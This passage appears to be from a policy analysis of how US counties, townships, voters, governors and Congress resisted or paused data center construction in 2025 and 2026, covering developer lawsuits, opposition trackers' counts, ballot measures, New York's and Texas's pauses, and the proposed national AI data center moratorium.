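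Two days later the developer and the landowners sued in state court, alleging unlawful exclusion. They would have had to prove a need for a data center in the township or the surrounding area. This is hard to prove because a data center's customers may live anywhere, so the township had a serious defense. But no Michigan appeals court had clearly decided how the test applies to data centers, and losing might have meant accepting the project on the developer's terms.

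The board settled in October through a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a judge signs and can enforce. The township let the project proceed, and the developer accepted limits on the site and promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects. That comes to roughly $6,000 per resident, although not all of it goes to the township. Residents did not get to vote on the judgment, which reversed the board's "no" vote in September.

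Saline Township's refusal gave it a reason to ask for money and conditions, but within about a month the township had agreed to a 1.4-gigawatt data center. A board that uses its veto this way still ends up with a data center, so its refusal shouldn't be counted as a limit on compute.

### Cases that localities won

Hood County, which had decided against a moratorium, did better in court than Hill County. Two developers claimed that their plans for campuses called Project Red and Project Yellow should receive automatic approval because the county had missed a statutory deadline to act on them. KTTZ (2026) reported that District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the claims with prejudice on July 21, 2026, so the developers cannot bring the same suit again.

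The county won on a plea to the jurisdiction, an argument that the court has no power to hear the claims. The ruling let the county continue reviewing the projects but did not establish that it could ban them. The victory was modest, but under automatic approval the county could not even have studied the plans.

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's direct challenge to a local data center moratorium, partly because the suit was inconsistent about what kind of property interest the developer had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. Other companies that sue before buying any land could have the same problem. A developer with an option might claim an interest in the land, in the contract or in a future permit, and each requires a different argument. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer could fix its complaint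 and try again.

### The cost of defending a good case

After RCM Hill sued, Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the suit a "bullying tactic" in the group's *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County*. The $100 million figure was frightening for a rural county, but RCM Hill was probably right that the moratorium was illegal. The worry about bullying is more serious where the local government would probably win.

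If a township has a 90% chance of winning, a full defense would cost $400,000, and a loss would cost another $5 million, then fighting has an expected cost of $900,000. That could be most of the township's annual budget, so a cautious board could reasonably settle a case it expected to win. The developer might also spend $400,000 on lawyers, but that is only 0.01% of the cost of a $4 billion campus.

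The rules on legal fees also favor developers. Under federal civil rights law, a developer that wins a takings or due process claim can usually recover its attorney fees from the county. A county that wins can recover its own fees only if the suit was frivolous. Developers can also sue board members personally. Members normally have immunity for their votes, as RCM Hill's complaint partly concedes, but being sued may still worry a part-time commissioner.

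Many small governments have liability insurance or belong to a pool that pays for lawyers, though policies often exclude compensation for a taking. Delay also hurts the developer. RCM Hill had to keep its land contracts in force, raise a $61.75 million deposit and meet ERCOT's deadlines, so a victory in 2028 would have been of little use to it. A township with clear authority and an insurer willing to pay for a long case may therefore be able to defend a lawsuit for longer than its own budget would allow.

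### H.R. 9262 and the property-rights objection

Rep. Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Local Control Protection Act, H.R. 9262, on June 11, 2026. He said it would protect small boroughs and townships from the "legal wrath of billion-dollar corporations" (Office of Rep. Rob Bresnahan, *Bresnahan Introduces Bill to Keep Data Center Decisions in Local Hands*, 2026).

Rep. Rob Bresnahan's data center bill would stop a company from suing a municipality in federal court over a refusal based on documented findings about public health, infrastructure, community character or similar concerns, according to his office's *U.S. Rep. Bresnahan introduces federal data center legislation amid proposals across NEPA*. It covers data centers that need at least 20 megawatts, according to a summary of the bill, and developers that sued over a refusal could lose access to federal permits.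 The House referred the bill to its Ways and Means and Judiciary committees. Axios rated its chances of passing as slim in *Congress wants in on the data center backlash*.

The bar on federal suits would not have protected Saline Township, where the developer sued in state court under state law. Pennsylvania developers also normally bring exclusion claims before local zoning boards and state courts, so Bresnahan's own constituents might get less protection than they expect. The bar might not have covered Hill County either, because the county passed a general moratorium instead of refusing a particular project on documented findings. The threat to federal permits could discourage some state suits, but only by developers that need one.

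Defenders of property rights have a good argument against H.R. 9262. Constitutional limits on local government matter most when an owner is unpopular, and a county board facing angry residents is not a neutral judge of what it owes the owner. Before *Knick*, landowners generally had to take takings claims to state court first, which often meant losing the chance of a federal hearing. The bill would bring back much of that system for one industry. A board could also attach findings about "community character" to almost any refusal.

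The objection concerns landowners as well as large companies. RCM Hill had agreed to pay four landowners more than $80 million for land that would be worth about $6 million at $7,100 an acre. A family in that position loses far more from a refusal than most of its neighbors do. It has no constitutional right to the highest offer, but it can reasonably want a judge to check whether the county followed the law.

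The threat to federal permits may be the hardest part to defend, because it would punish developers for suing even when their claims are sound. Congress could address the cost of litigation more directly by letting municipalities recover their legal fees whenever they defeat a developer's suit. A township could then afford to defend a strong case without preventing developers from bringing sound claims.

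## What local opposition has stopped

Saline Township rejected a 1.4-gigawatt data center in September 2025 and agreed to it in October. Fortune (2026) reported that construction began within weeks. A list of stopped projects made between the two decisions would have wrongly included it as one of the largest. All such counts are uncertain because stopped projects can return and developers often withdraw for several reasons at once. Most published figures come from two trackers, Data Center Watch and Heatmap, which count different things.

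### Blocked or delayed projects

In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an AI security company. It gives away summaries and sells the full reports, so it has some interest in making opposition look important. But it published its definitions and a description of each major case in its first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers roughly the two years to March 2025:

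- A project is *blocked* if officials deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition.
- A project is *delayed* if something has disrupted its original timeline but the developer is still seeking approval. The cause might be a longer review, a lawsuit or a temporary denial.

The "delayed" category is broad. The first list included a 300-megawatt campus that the Province Group proposed for Powhatan County, Virginia. The planning commission deferred the project in July 2024, and the county approved it 3-2 in October. Data Center Watch still counted the $3 billion project as delayed in March 2025, partly because the utility had not yet built a substation and power lines. The three months between deferral and approval were a short wait, given that a rezoning alone can take one to two years.

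Many projects also run late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) wrote that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects on the blocked list. That looks like a misreading, since Data Center Watch's report describes local objections to all six.

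### Canceled projects

Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, counts only projects that developers or officials canceled after local pushback, drawing on press accounts, public records and company announcements. Its *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) found at least 20 such projects in the first quarter of 2026, worth $41.7 billion. If the two trackers covered roughly the same projects, only about a quarter of Data Center Watch's 75 were canceled and the rest were delayed.

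| Period | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | Canceled (Heatmap) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No separate figure | 6 projects |
| April to June 2025 | 20 projects, $98 billion | 4 in the first half of the year |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 projects, $130 billion | At least 20 projects, 3.5 GW |
| April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | No figure |

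The spring 2025 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, and the spring 2026 figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The dollar total for 2025 is a little uncertain because Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion. Adding the quarters together may also count some projects twice, since a project could be delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next.

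A few very large proposals account for much of the canceled investment. The largest cancellation in early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a 1-gigawatt data center near Port St. Lucie, Florida, worth up to $13.5 billion, almost a third of Heatmap's total for the quarter. The developers had promised to supply their own water and hide the buildings from the road, but they lost a planning board vote in October 2025. They withdrew in February, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI. Heatmap reasonably counts this as a local victory, though the governor's proposal may also have influenced the developers.

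Another firm, Relae, counted 16 cancellations between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier, with $64 billion of planned investment lost, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Relae may define a cancellation differently from Heatmap, so its lower count does not necessarily mean that cancellations fell from Heatmap's 20.

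### How often opposition succeeds

Opponents sometimes cite Heatmap's data, reported in Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, showing that roughly 40% of projects that face sustained local opposition are cancelled. This rate covers only those projects, so it should not be read as the chance that any new data center will fail.

The 40% figure covers only contested projects, which Heatmap defines as those that local organizers, citizens' groups or environmental organizations are actively working against. In January 2026, 99 of the country's 770 planned data centers were contested. If 40% of those 99 eventually failed, opposition would have stopped about 40 projects, or 5% of all planned data centers.

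The true share could be higher. Heatmap has called its list preliminary and probably an undercount, and many of the other 671 projects had not yet reached a public hearing. Opposition has also grown since January. But the 40% could be too high even for contested projects, because a canceled data center is more likely to make the news than a failed petition.

The 45 projects that ran into trouble in spring 2026 made up more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. A tracker of opposition tends to find projects because somebody is opposing them, so this share is probably a poor guide to the average data center.

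The research firm SemiAnalysis made a related criticism of a claim that half of the US data centers planned for 2026 had been canceled or delayed. The claim relied on data from the firm Sightline, which SemiAnalysis thinks mostly covers large, publicly announced projects. Many of these are speculative, and their developers have little experience. Some would have failed even without local opposition, so a tracker that credits their full announced value to the opposition will overstate its effect.

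### Where three refused projects went

A community's refusal can end a project, shrink it or lead the developer to build it elsewhere (*displacement*). Data Center Watch's method tends to hide displacement because, when a developer withdraws one proposal and files a similar one nearby, they count as one blocked project and one new one.

In May 2024, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents pressed local authorities not to rezone the land. In August, it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Residents had stopped the project at the first site, but it accounts for more than three-quarters of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch listed as blocked in its first report. Most of that investment was therefore proposed again within three months, though the second project could also have failed.

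The planning commission of Henrico County, Virginia, deferred DC Blox's proposed 50-megawatt data center in July 2024 over noise and appearance, and the company withdrew the proposal in November. Three months later, DC Blox proposed a single-story, 65,000-square-foot building, a third of the original size, on a part of the same site that did not need rezoning. The new building would be smaller and farther from neighbors' homes, but the county had lost its strongest means of blocking the project, which was to refuse rezoning. DC Blox still needed the county to approve its site plan.

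QTS and Compass planned the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion data center complex on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia. Prince William County approved the rezoning, and opponents sued the county. A judge dismissed one of their lawsuits in October 2024, and they appealed. In early July 2026, QTS abandoned the project after protests and legal challenges, S&P Global reported.

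This was the largest project in Data Center Watch's first report and made up more than half of the $46 billion in projects the report listed as delayed. Its cancellation shows that a long delay can end a project, and that residents can sometimes stop one their own county wants. QTS is also adding buildings to its Henrico County campus, but that expansion joined the FAST-41 program three months before the company abandoned the Manassas project, so it is hard to call the expansion a replacement.

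These cases are too few to estimate a rate of displacement. The other four projects on the original blocked list were worth only $3.3 billion together, and no successor to any of them appears in the report. A developer with $14 billion to spend may have more reason to try again than one with $400 million.

### Local moratoriums

A town that sees a developer leave the next county has reason to think it will be next. Many local governments now pause data centers before anyone has applied to build one. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, gives several examples from the summer of 2026:

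| Place | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months | Developers had approached neighboring communities |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year | Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | The county wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 | Limited local water supply |

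The moratoriums in these examples and in the cases from Utah and Texas usually last six to 18 months. Superior's moratorium cannot stop Google from building across the state line, but it can stop a second company from building in Superior. If enough neighboring communities adopt moratoriums, a developer refused in one place will have fewer others to turn to. The city council of Jefferson, Texas, only passed a resolution opposing data centers, which does not stop anyone from applying to build one.

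Independence County's moratorium runs for more than five years, far beyond the one-year mark in *Tahoe-Sierra*, so it is the most exposed to a legal challenge. But it restricts only one use of the land, and no proposal was pending when the county adopted it. A company that arrives later will have trouble arguing that the moratorium upset its plans.

It is too early to know what most moratoriums will lead to, because a one-year pause adopted in 2026 will not expire until 2027. The outcomes so far vary. Box Elder County replaced its moratorium with a permanent ban on large data centers, while Hill County settled for a checklist of studies. Some places skip the pause. By September, a Kentucky county had become the first in its state to ban data center construction permanently.

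A moratorium can also end in approval under new rules, which is its official purpose. When a county spends a year writing noise limits and setbacks, it tells developers what it will accept, which may disappoint residents who hoped for a ban. Moratoriums therefore should not all be counted as refusals.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives a slightly lower total and reports that 77% of voters sided against data centers. Citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures.

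The measures in these contests did different things, so Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters in all but one banned data centers or halted every planned facility.

| Type of measure | Examples | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, Ohio; one community each in California and Florida | Keeps out every new data center |
| Ban above a size | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Keeps out data centers that use more than 25 megawatts |
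| Voter approval | One community in Wisconsin | Sends any development costing more than $450 million to a public vote |
| Advisory question | Several in Illinois, one in New Jersey | Tells officials what voters think |

The 25-megawatt limit would exclude almost any campus built to train large AI models but allow a smaller data center that serves a hospital or a bank. An advisory vote would not block either project, although a board member who ignores the result may soon be voted out.

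A binding ban also changes how a town can bargain. Saline Township could give up its veto in exchange for $14 million and limits on the site because its board had the power to approve the project. If voters have banned data centers, the council can't offer approval, so a developer is more likely to sue, lobby the state legislature or leave.

Most of the measures set rules for future projects rather than deciding whether a particular one could go ahead. The Ohio bans apply to a size or type of building, not to a specific company. Boulder City's vote related to an active dispute, but it covered city land, and the developer had already moved its plans to a federal parcel. Some of the towns where opponents won may never have attracted a large data center, so the 40 victories do not mean that 40 projects were canceled.

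The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments, including data centers. Applied Digital had started building a large data center near Harwood in 2025. Residents may have found the actual project less alarming than they had expected, but a single small town is weak evidence.

Towns that hold such votes are not typical, because opponents usually have to organize before a question reaches the ballot. But they may not be very unusual. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before the election, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

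### Before and after July 2025

Federal pressure has not weakened local opposition to data centers. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has repeatedly told communities that data centers are in the national interest. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) quotes the president as saying that communities that oppose them "want to end up being backwards and poor".

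Heatmap counted four cancellations in the first half of 2025, 21 in the second half, and at least 20 in the following three months. Data Center Watch, by contrast, counted 20 blocked or delayed projects in the quarter before the order and at most 28 in the two quarters after it, a lower quarterly rate. Its count jumped to 75 only in early 2026. The two patterns are compatible because a fight often lasts for months before the developer gives up, so some of the projects canceled in late 2025 had probably run into trouble in the spring.

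It is harder to tell whether federal pressure increased opposition. The order took no power away from county boards, so it gave people at rezoning hearings little to object to. Developers were also proposing many more data centers, which Bisnow says accounts for part of the rise in cancellations. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026. By the summer it had reached only 843. The federal order, signed in July 2025, does not obviously explain that timing.

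The polls show a clear trend but not its cause:

- Before the order, Data Center Watch's first report cited a survey in which a majority supported data centers in general but most people were skeptical of one in their own community.
- In late 2025, an Ipsos survey found nearly half of Americans against a new data center nearby, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. By June 2026, 59% would oppose one in their community, as reported in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.
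- Heatmap's own polling went from a roughly even split to a majority strongly opposed within nine months, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*.

Question wording may have differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. But every poll moved in the same direction, and local skepticism began before the administration acted.

Electricity prices are a more likely cause of local opposition than federal permitting. In Heatmap's May 2026 poll of 4,118 registered voters, 67% of people aged 18 to 34 put the strongest blame for higher prices on data centers, compared with 44% of those over 65. People can hold that view without having heard of Executive Order 14318. Concern about water also predates the order. It came up in more than 40% of the disputes Heatmap reviewed for 2025, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike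 on Local Pushback*.

The best evidence that federal action increased opposition comes from Boulder City, where residents became more outspoken after the Bureau of Land Management bypassed them. Elsewhere, the president's support for data centers has at least failed to win over many of his own voters. Most of the 2025 cancellations were in states he carried in 2024, partly because developers like to build there. But Republican county boards could have followed his lead and approved the projects, and many did not.

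### What a county gives up

Supporters of data centers argue that they bring economic growth, jobs and a bigger tax base, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research center in New York. A county that refuses a data center, or pauses all of them, gives up some of each benefit.

Tax revenue is usually a better argument for a data center than jobs. The minimum terms for Texas's longest sales-tax exemption work out to one job for every $12.5 million of investment. Construction employs many more people, but only for a few years. The tax revenue can be large and last for decades. A $10 billion project on the same terms as the one in Berkeley County, West Virginia, would bring the county commission and local schools almost $39 million a year combined.

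The school district that would have collected taxes from a proposed Google data center publicly supported the project and hoped for an educational partnership with the company, Heatmap reported. Local officials rejected the data center anyway, and some criticized colleagues who had backed it.

A moratorium costs a county less than a refusal if the developer waits. At Berkeley's rates, a one-year pause would delay the $39 million by a year. If the developer leaves, the county loses that sum every year. If the data center goes to the next county, residents of the county that refused could also pay higher power bills because of a data center that pays them no tax, since both counties may buy power from the same utility. The size of the loss depends on the state. A Pennsylvania township gives up much less by refusing because it cannot tax the servers.

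The clearest reversals so far were in Saline Township and Hill County, which changed course after developers sued them. New enthusiasm for tax revenue had little to do with either reversal. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus, but the city council approved it two months later, in September 2024. The developer still needed approval of its site plan.

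Elections have mostly pushed local governments to resist data centers. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member who had supported an Amazon data center. In King George County, Virginia, a newly elected board reopened a $6 billion agreement that its predecessor had made with Amazon. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials over a $100 million project, and the new board canceled it. An official who thinks the tax revenue is worth the noise therefore has to persuade residents before the next election, and developers have not made that easy. Adam Waitkunas, who runs a public relations firm for the industry, told Bisnow that the industry was "really behind" in dealing with community opposition. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the November votes suggest he is right.

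## Statewide pauses and the proposed national moratorium

Governors face the same voters as county boards. In summer 2026, Democrat Kathy Hochul of New York and Republican Greg Abbott of Texas held up approvals for large data centers across their states. A governor's pause also covers places where the local board would have approved projects, so it could limit construction far more than any one county can.

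More than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums on data centers by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, reported that lawmakers in 15 states had proposed statewide versions by mid-July, but that only the bills in Maine and New York had reached a governor, and neither governor had signed.

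| Measure | What it holds up | What ends it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | A statewide environmental review | In force |
| New York bill | Certain permits for data centers of 20 MW or more | One year | Awaiting Hochul's decision |
| Texas directive | Connections to the main state grid | An audit of proposed data centers | Audit due to finish in December |
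| Maine bill | Large data centers | A set date | Vetoed in April |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Construction and expansion nationwide | New federal AI laws | Introduced |

### New York

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, creating the first statewide pause. The order does not ban construction. It tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop work on discretionary permits for building or expanding data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The order leaves three things alone:

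- facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including the state's own Empire AI research consortium;
- applications that the department had declared complete before July 14; and
- every permit that a local government issues.

The 300-megawatt campus would probably need a state air permit for its diesel generators, so the order would delay it in New York. But the town could still rezone the farm during the pause. Since rezoning alone can take one to two years, a developer that had not yet gone to the town board might lose no time. The order would hurt a developer much more if it already had local approvals but had not completed its state application.

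Hochul said the state had 30 applications pending (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The pause may freeze fewer than that, because some projects could be exempt or need no discretionary state permit. By May, data centers had asked New York's grid operator for nearly 12 gigawatts, enough for about 40 campuses of 300 megawatts each. More than two-thirds of that capacity had joined the queue in 2025.

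In May, Hochul told reporters that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" and did not want to be inhospitable to a growing industry. The legislature passed its own moratorium in June. An aide described her order as the fastest way to act while she negotiated with legislators, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order emphasizes electricity bills and says ordinary customers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large users need. Voters supported the pause by two to one in an August Siena University poll, and Hochul put it at the center of her reelection campaign.

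Hochul has described the pause as lasting about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The pause continues until the state's Department of Public Service publishes a final environmental impact statement and its findings. The department must first study how data centers affect energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities, then take public comments and hold a hearing.

No developer appears to have challenged the order in court. A developer could argue that state law sets deadlines for permit decisions and that a governor cannot suspend them by executive order. A takings claim would be weak in the first year, but the order's lack of an end date could become a problem later, given the Supreme Court's warning in *Tahoe-Sierra* about moratoriums that last longer than a year.

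Combs (2026) reports in *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* that President Trump condemned the pause and said Hochul had political motives. But the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws might have trouble challenging the order, because it covers any large data center, whether or not it runs AI, and justifies the pause on grid and environmental grounds.

The order also directed the state's development agency to help towns bargain with developers. The Hochul administration suggests that a community should receive $1 million in benefits for each megawatt, so the town hosting the 300-megawatt campus would receive $300 million. Saline Township, Michigan, settled for about $14 million from a 1.4-gigawatt project, or $10,000 a megawatt, which is one-hundredth of New York's suggested rate. Developers could refuse to pay that rate because it is only guidance, but a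 town board that knows the figure is less likely to accept a small benefit such as a new fire engine. The guideline also assumes that the state will eventually let data centers be built.

The legislature's bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, would go further than the order. Its one-year moratorium would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, and it would create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. These centers would have to supply their own energy, part of it renewable, and pay for programs in their host communities. Unlike the order, the bill would exempt projects that have already started construction.

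The bill passed the Senate 44-16 and the Assembly 102-39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Both votes were just above the two-thirds of all members needed to override a veto. But New York's legislature rarely overrides vetoes, and a newly elected legislature takes over in January. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that legislators and environmental advocates were still rallying for her signature on December 2.

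Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the bill, and its president called her position "pretty moderate". The group may only consider the order the less harmful of the two. But companies would probably be fighting the order if they expected it to do lasting damage to their plans.

### Texas

A pause in Texas could matter much more, because developers want to build so much there. In August 2026, more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the state's main grid, about 90% of them data centers. Their combined requests totaled over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Many of those projects will never be built, but the queue is about 40 times the size of New York's.

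On August 3, Abbott told the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit every data center moving through the connection process before they approved any more. Each developer had to disclose:

- its tax breaks and other public money;
- how much power it would take from the grid and generate itself;
- how much water it would use, and from where;
- what it would do about noise, light and traffic; and
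- who owned the project.

Any project that failed to meet the state's requirements was to be denied a connection.

Abbott had previously worked to make Texas the center of the data center boom. He was responding partly to public anger and partly to companies' failure to report their water and electricity use. The utility commission had asked 377 companies for this information, and only 28 had replied by June. A Republican legislator called this "pretty pathetic", and Abbott cited it as a reason for the audit.

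**Legal force.** Abbott's letter did not change the commission's rules. ERCOT was due to tell developers on August 7 how it had classified their projects in Batch Zero, the study RCM Hill had wanted to join. ERCOT had to ask the commission for an exception to miss that date, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). The underlying authority comes from Senate Bill 6, a 2025 statute that requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and, in some circumstances, to cut their demand (Troutman 2026). Two weeks before Abbott's letter, the commission's chair had asked the legislature for more power over the industry.

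In practice, though, the letter led ERCOT to postpone Batch Zero the same day. Unlike Hill County, the governor delayed every project in the study at once, presumably including RCM Hill's, with no obvious risk of having to pay anyone.

The letter did not specify whether the audit covered the whole queue or only Batch Zero, or whether a project could go ahead once it had passed. In September ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), which suggests that it was not auditing all 1,800 projects. The letter also left two large gaps. A data center with its own power plant and no grid connection does not need ERCOT's approval, and neither does one in El Paso, which is on a different grid and already has several large data centers.

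New York's order works almost the opposite way. It would stop a campus that ran on its own gas turbines, because the campus would need a state air permit, while Abbott's letter would not have. To pause all large data centers, a state would have to hold up both environmental permits and grid connections.

Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and wanted legislation. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat running against Abbott, complained that his pause could last a single day. The pause lasted longer than that, and ERCOT said it would approve no large data centers until after the November elections and expected to finish the audit in December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. By November 18, the state's environmental regulators had already resumed reviewing data center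 permits, according to Rains (2026) in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, hoped the audit would separate responsible developers from the rest, and that may be the most likely result. A pause could therefore help the largest builders, because a well-funded company can fill in a questionnaire about its water supply and might connect sooner if the audit removes speculative projects from the queue ahead of it.

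### Maine, Pennsylvania and Maryland

Maine almost enacted a moratorium before New York. Its legislature passed one in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She was open to a pause but objected to this one because it did not exempt a data center planned in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill and wanted the project. A statewide pause takes away a town's power to approve a data center, and that led to the veto in Maine. Mills's successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, so legislators may well try again in 2027.

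The governors of Pennsylvania and Maryland issued executive orders that set conditions on data centers without pausing them. Developers that accept the state's terms can keep building, and counties keep their zoning vote. This approach suits a governor who wants the investment but has to answer for electricity bills, as Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro did. Shapiro also backed the model zoning ordinance.

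### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

On March 25, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would immediately stop the construction of new AI data centers and the expansion of existing ones across the country. The pause would last until federal law ensured three things:

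- AI is safe and effective;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics; and
- AI does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections and require data centers to report their finances, water and energy use, and workers' pay.

The bill has no end date, which may be its most important feature. Companies can currently keep building if Congress fails to agree on AI legislation. Under the bill, construction would stay frozen instead, which would give companies a strong reason to help pass safeguards. But the conditions for lifting the pause are so broad that people could argue for years over whether a law met them. If Congress can't reach a consensus on AI, the pause might stay in place by default, an outcome that some supporters want but most members would fear.

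Unlike the governors' measures, this one is openly about AI. Sanders's office described it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, including Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. Her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), words the safety condition slightly differently. It refers to "long-term economic and social stability," while the March announcement referred to threats to "the future of humanity." Ocasio-Cortez still mentions existential harm, but the new wording might be easier to accept for colleagues who worry mainly about jobs.

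The bill's central idea got a more surprising endorsement in June, when Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey called for a federal moratorium. Pallone is a moderate and the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles energy and technology bills. Sanders told Politico in July that people had dismissed a moratorium as radical only months earlier. But Long and Webb found that the idea had not gained wide support among congressional Democrats.

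Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Sen. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum have objected on similar grounds. If the United States stopped building data centers while China continued, China would gain computing power every month, and the United States would have less influence over how the most capable models were used.

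The sponsors respond by pointing to the export ban, which Sanders's office says would end a global race by denying American hardware to countries without safeguards. The office also cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who have said they would support slowing down.

This answer is only partly convincing. An export ban could slow countries that rely on American chips, but China also makes its own and could keep building with those. Hassabis and Amodei said they wanted other countries to slow down too, so their statements support an international agreement, which the bill does not require. But Gottheimer exaggerated when he described the moratorium as packing up and going home, because American companies could keep using their existing data centers. A short pause might reduce the United States' lead only a little, while an indefinite one could reduce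 it a great deal, and the bill does not say which it would be.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

Texas changed the most. Hinojosa defeated Abbott and will take office in January 2027. During the campaign, she urged him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. The legislature also convenes in January, so she may not need a long pause. Abbott had also asked legislators to regulate data centers in the 2027 session, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. Some new limits seem likely, perhaps through rules on who pays for power lines and which data centers get tax breaks. A ban would be much harder to pass in a state that has approved so many data centers.

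The new agriculture commissioner, Clayton Tucker, is the first Democrat in that office in 40 years and wants to help communities that are fighting data centers. His office has no say over grid connections, so his help would mostly be public support from an officeholder.

In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has called for a pause on construction. Ruddock reported that Democrats also won a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission, giving them control for the first time since 1996. That may affect data centers more than the governor's position does, because the commission sets electricity rates and decides whether the state's largest utility can build new power plants. Kansas and Alaska also looked likely to elect governors who supported moratoriums, though neither race was settled when Ruddock wrote. Virginia, the largest data center market, did not vote for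 governor because it holds those elections in odd-numbered years.

The Senate will gain at least two critics of the data center industry, though neither one's position amounts to support for a national pause. James Talarico of Texas opposes his state's tax exemption for data centers. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants federal regulation and supported a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township, where the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory want to build.

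The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. A national moratorium therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or Republicans abandon him on the issue.

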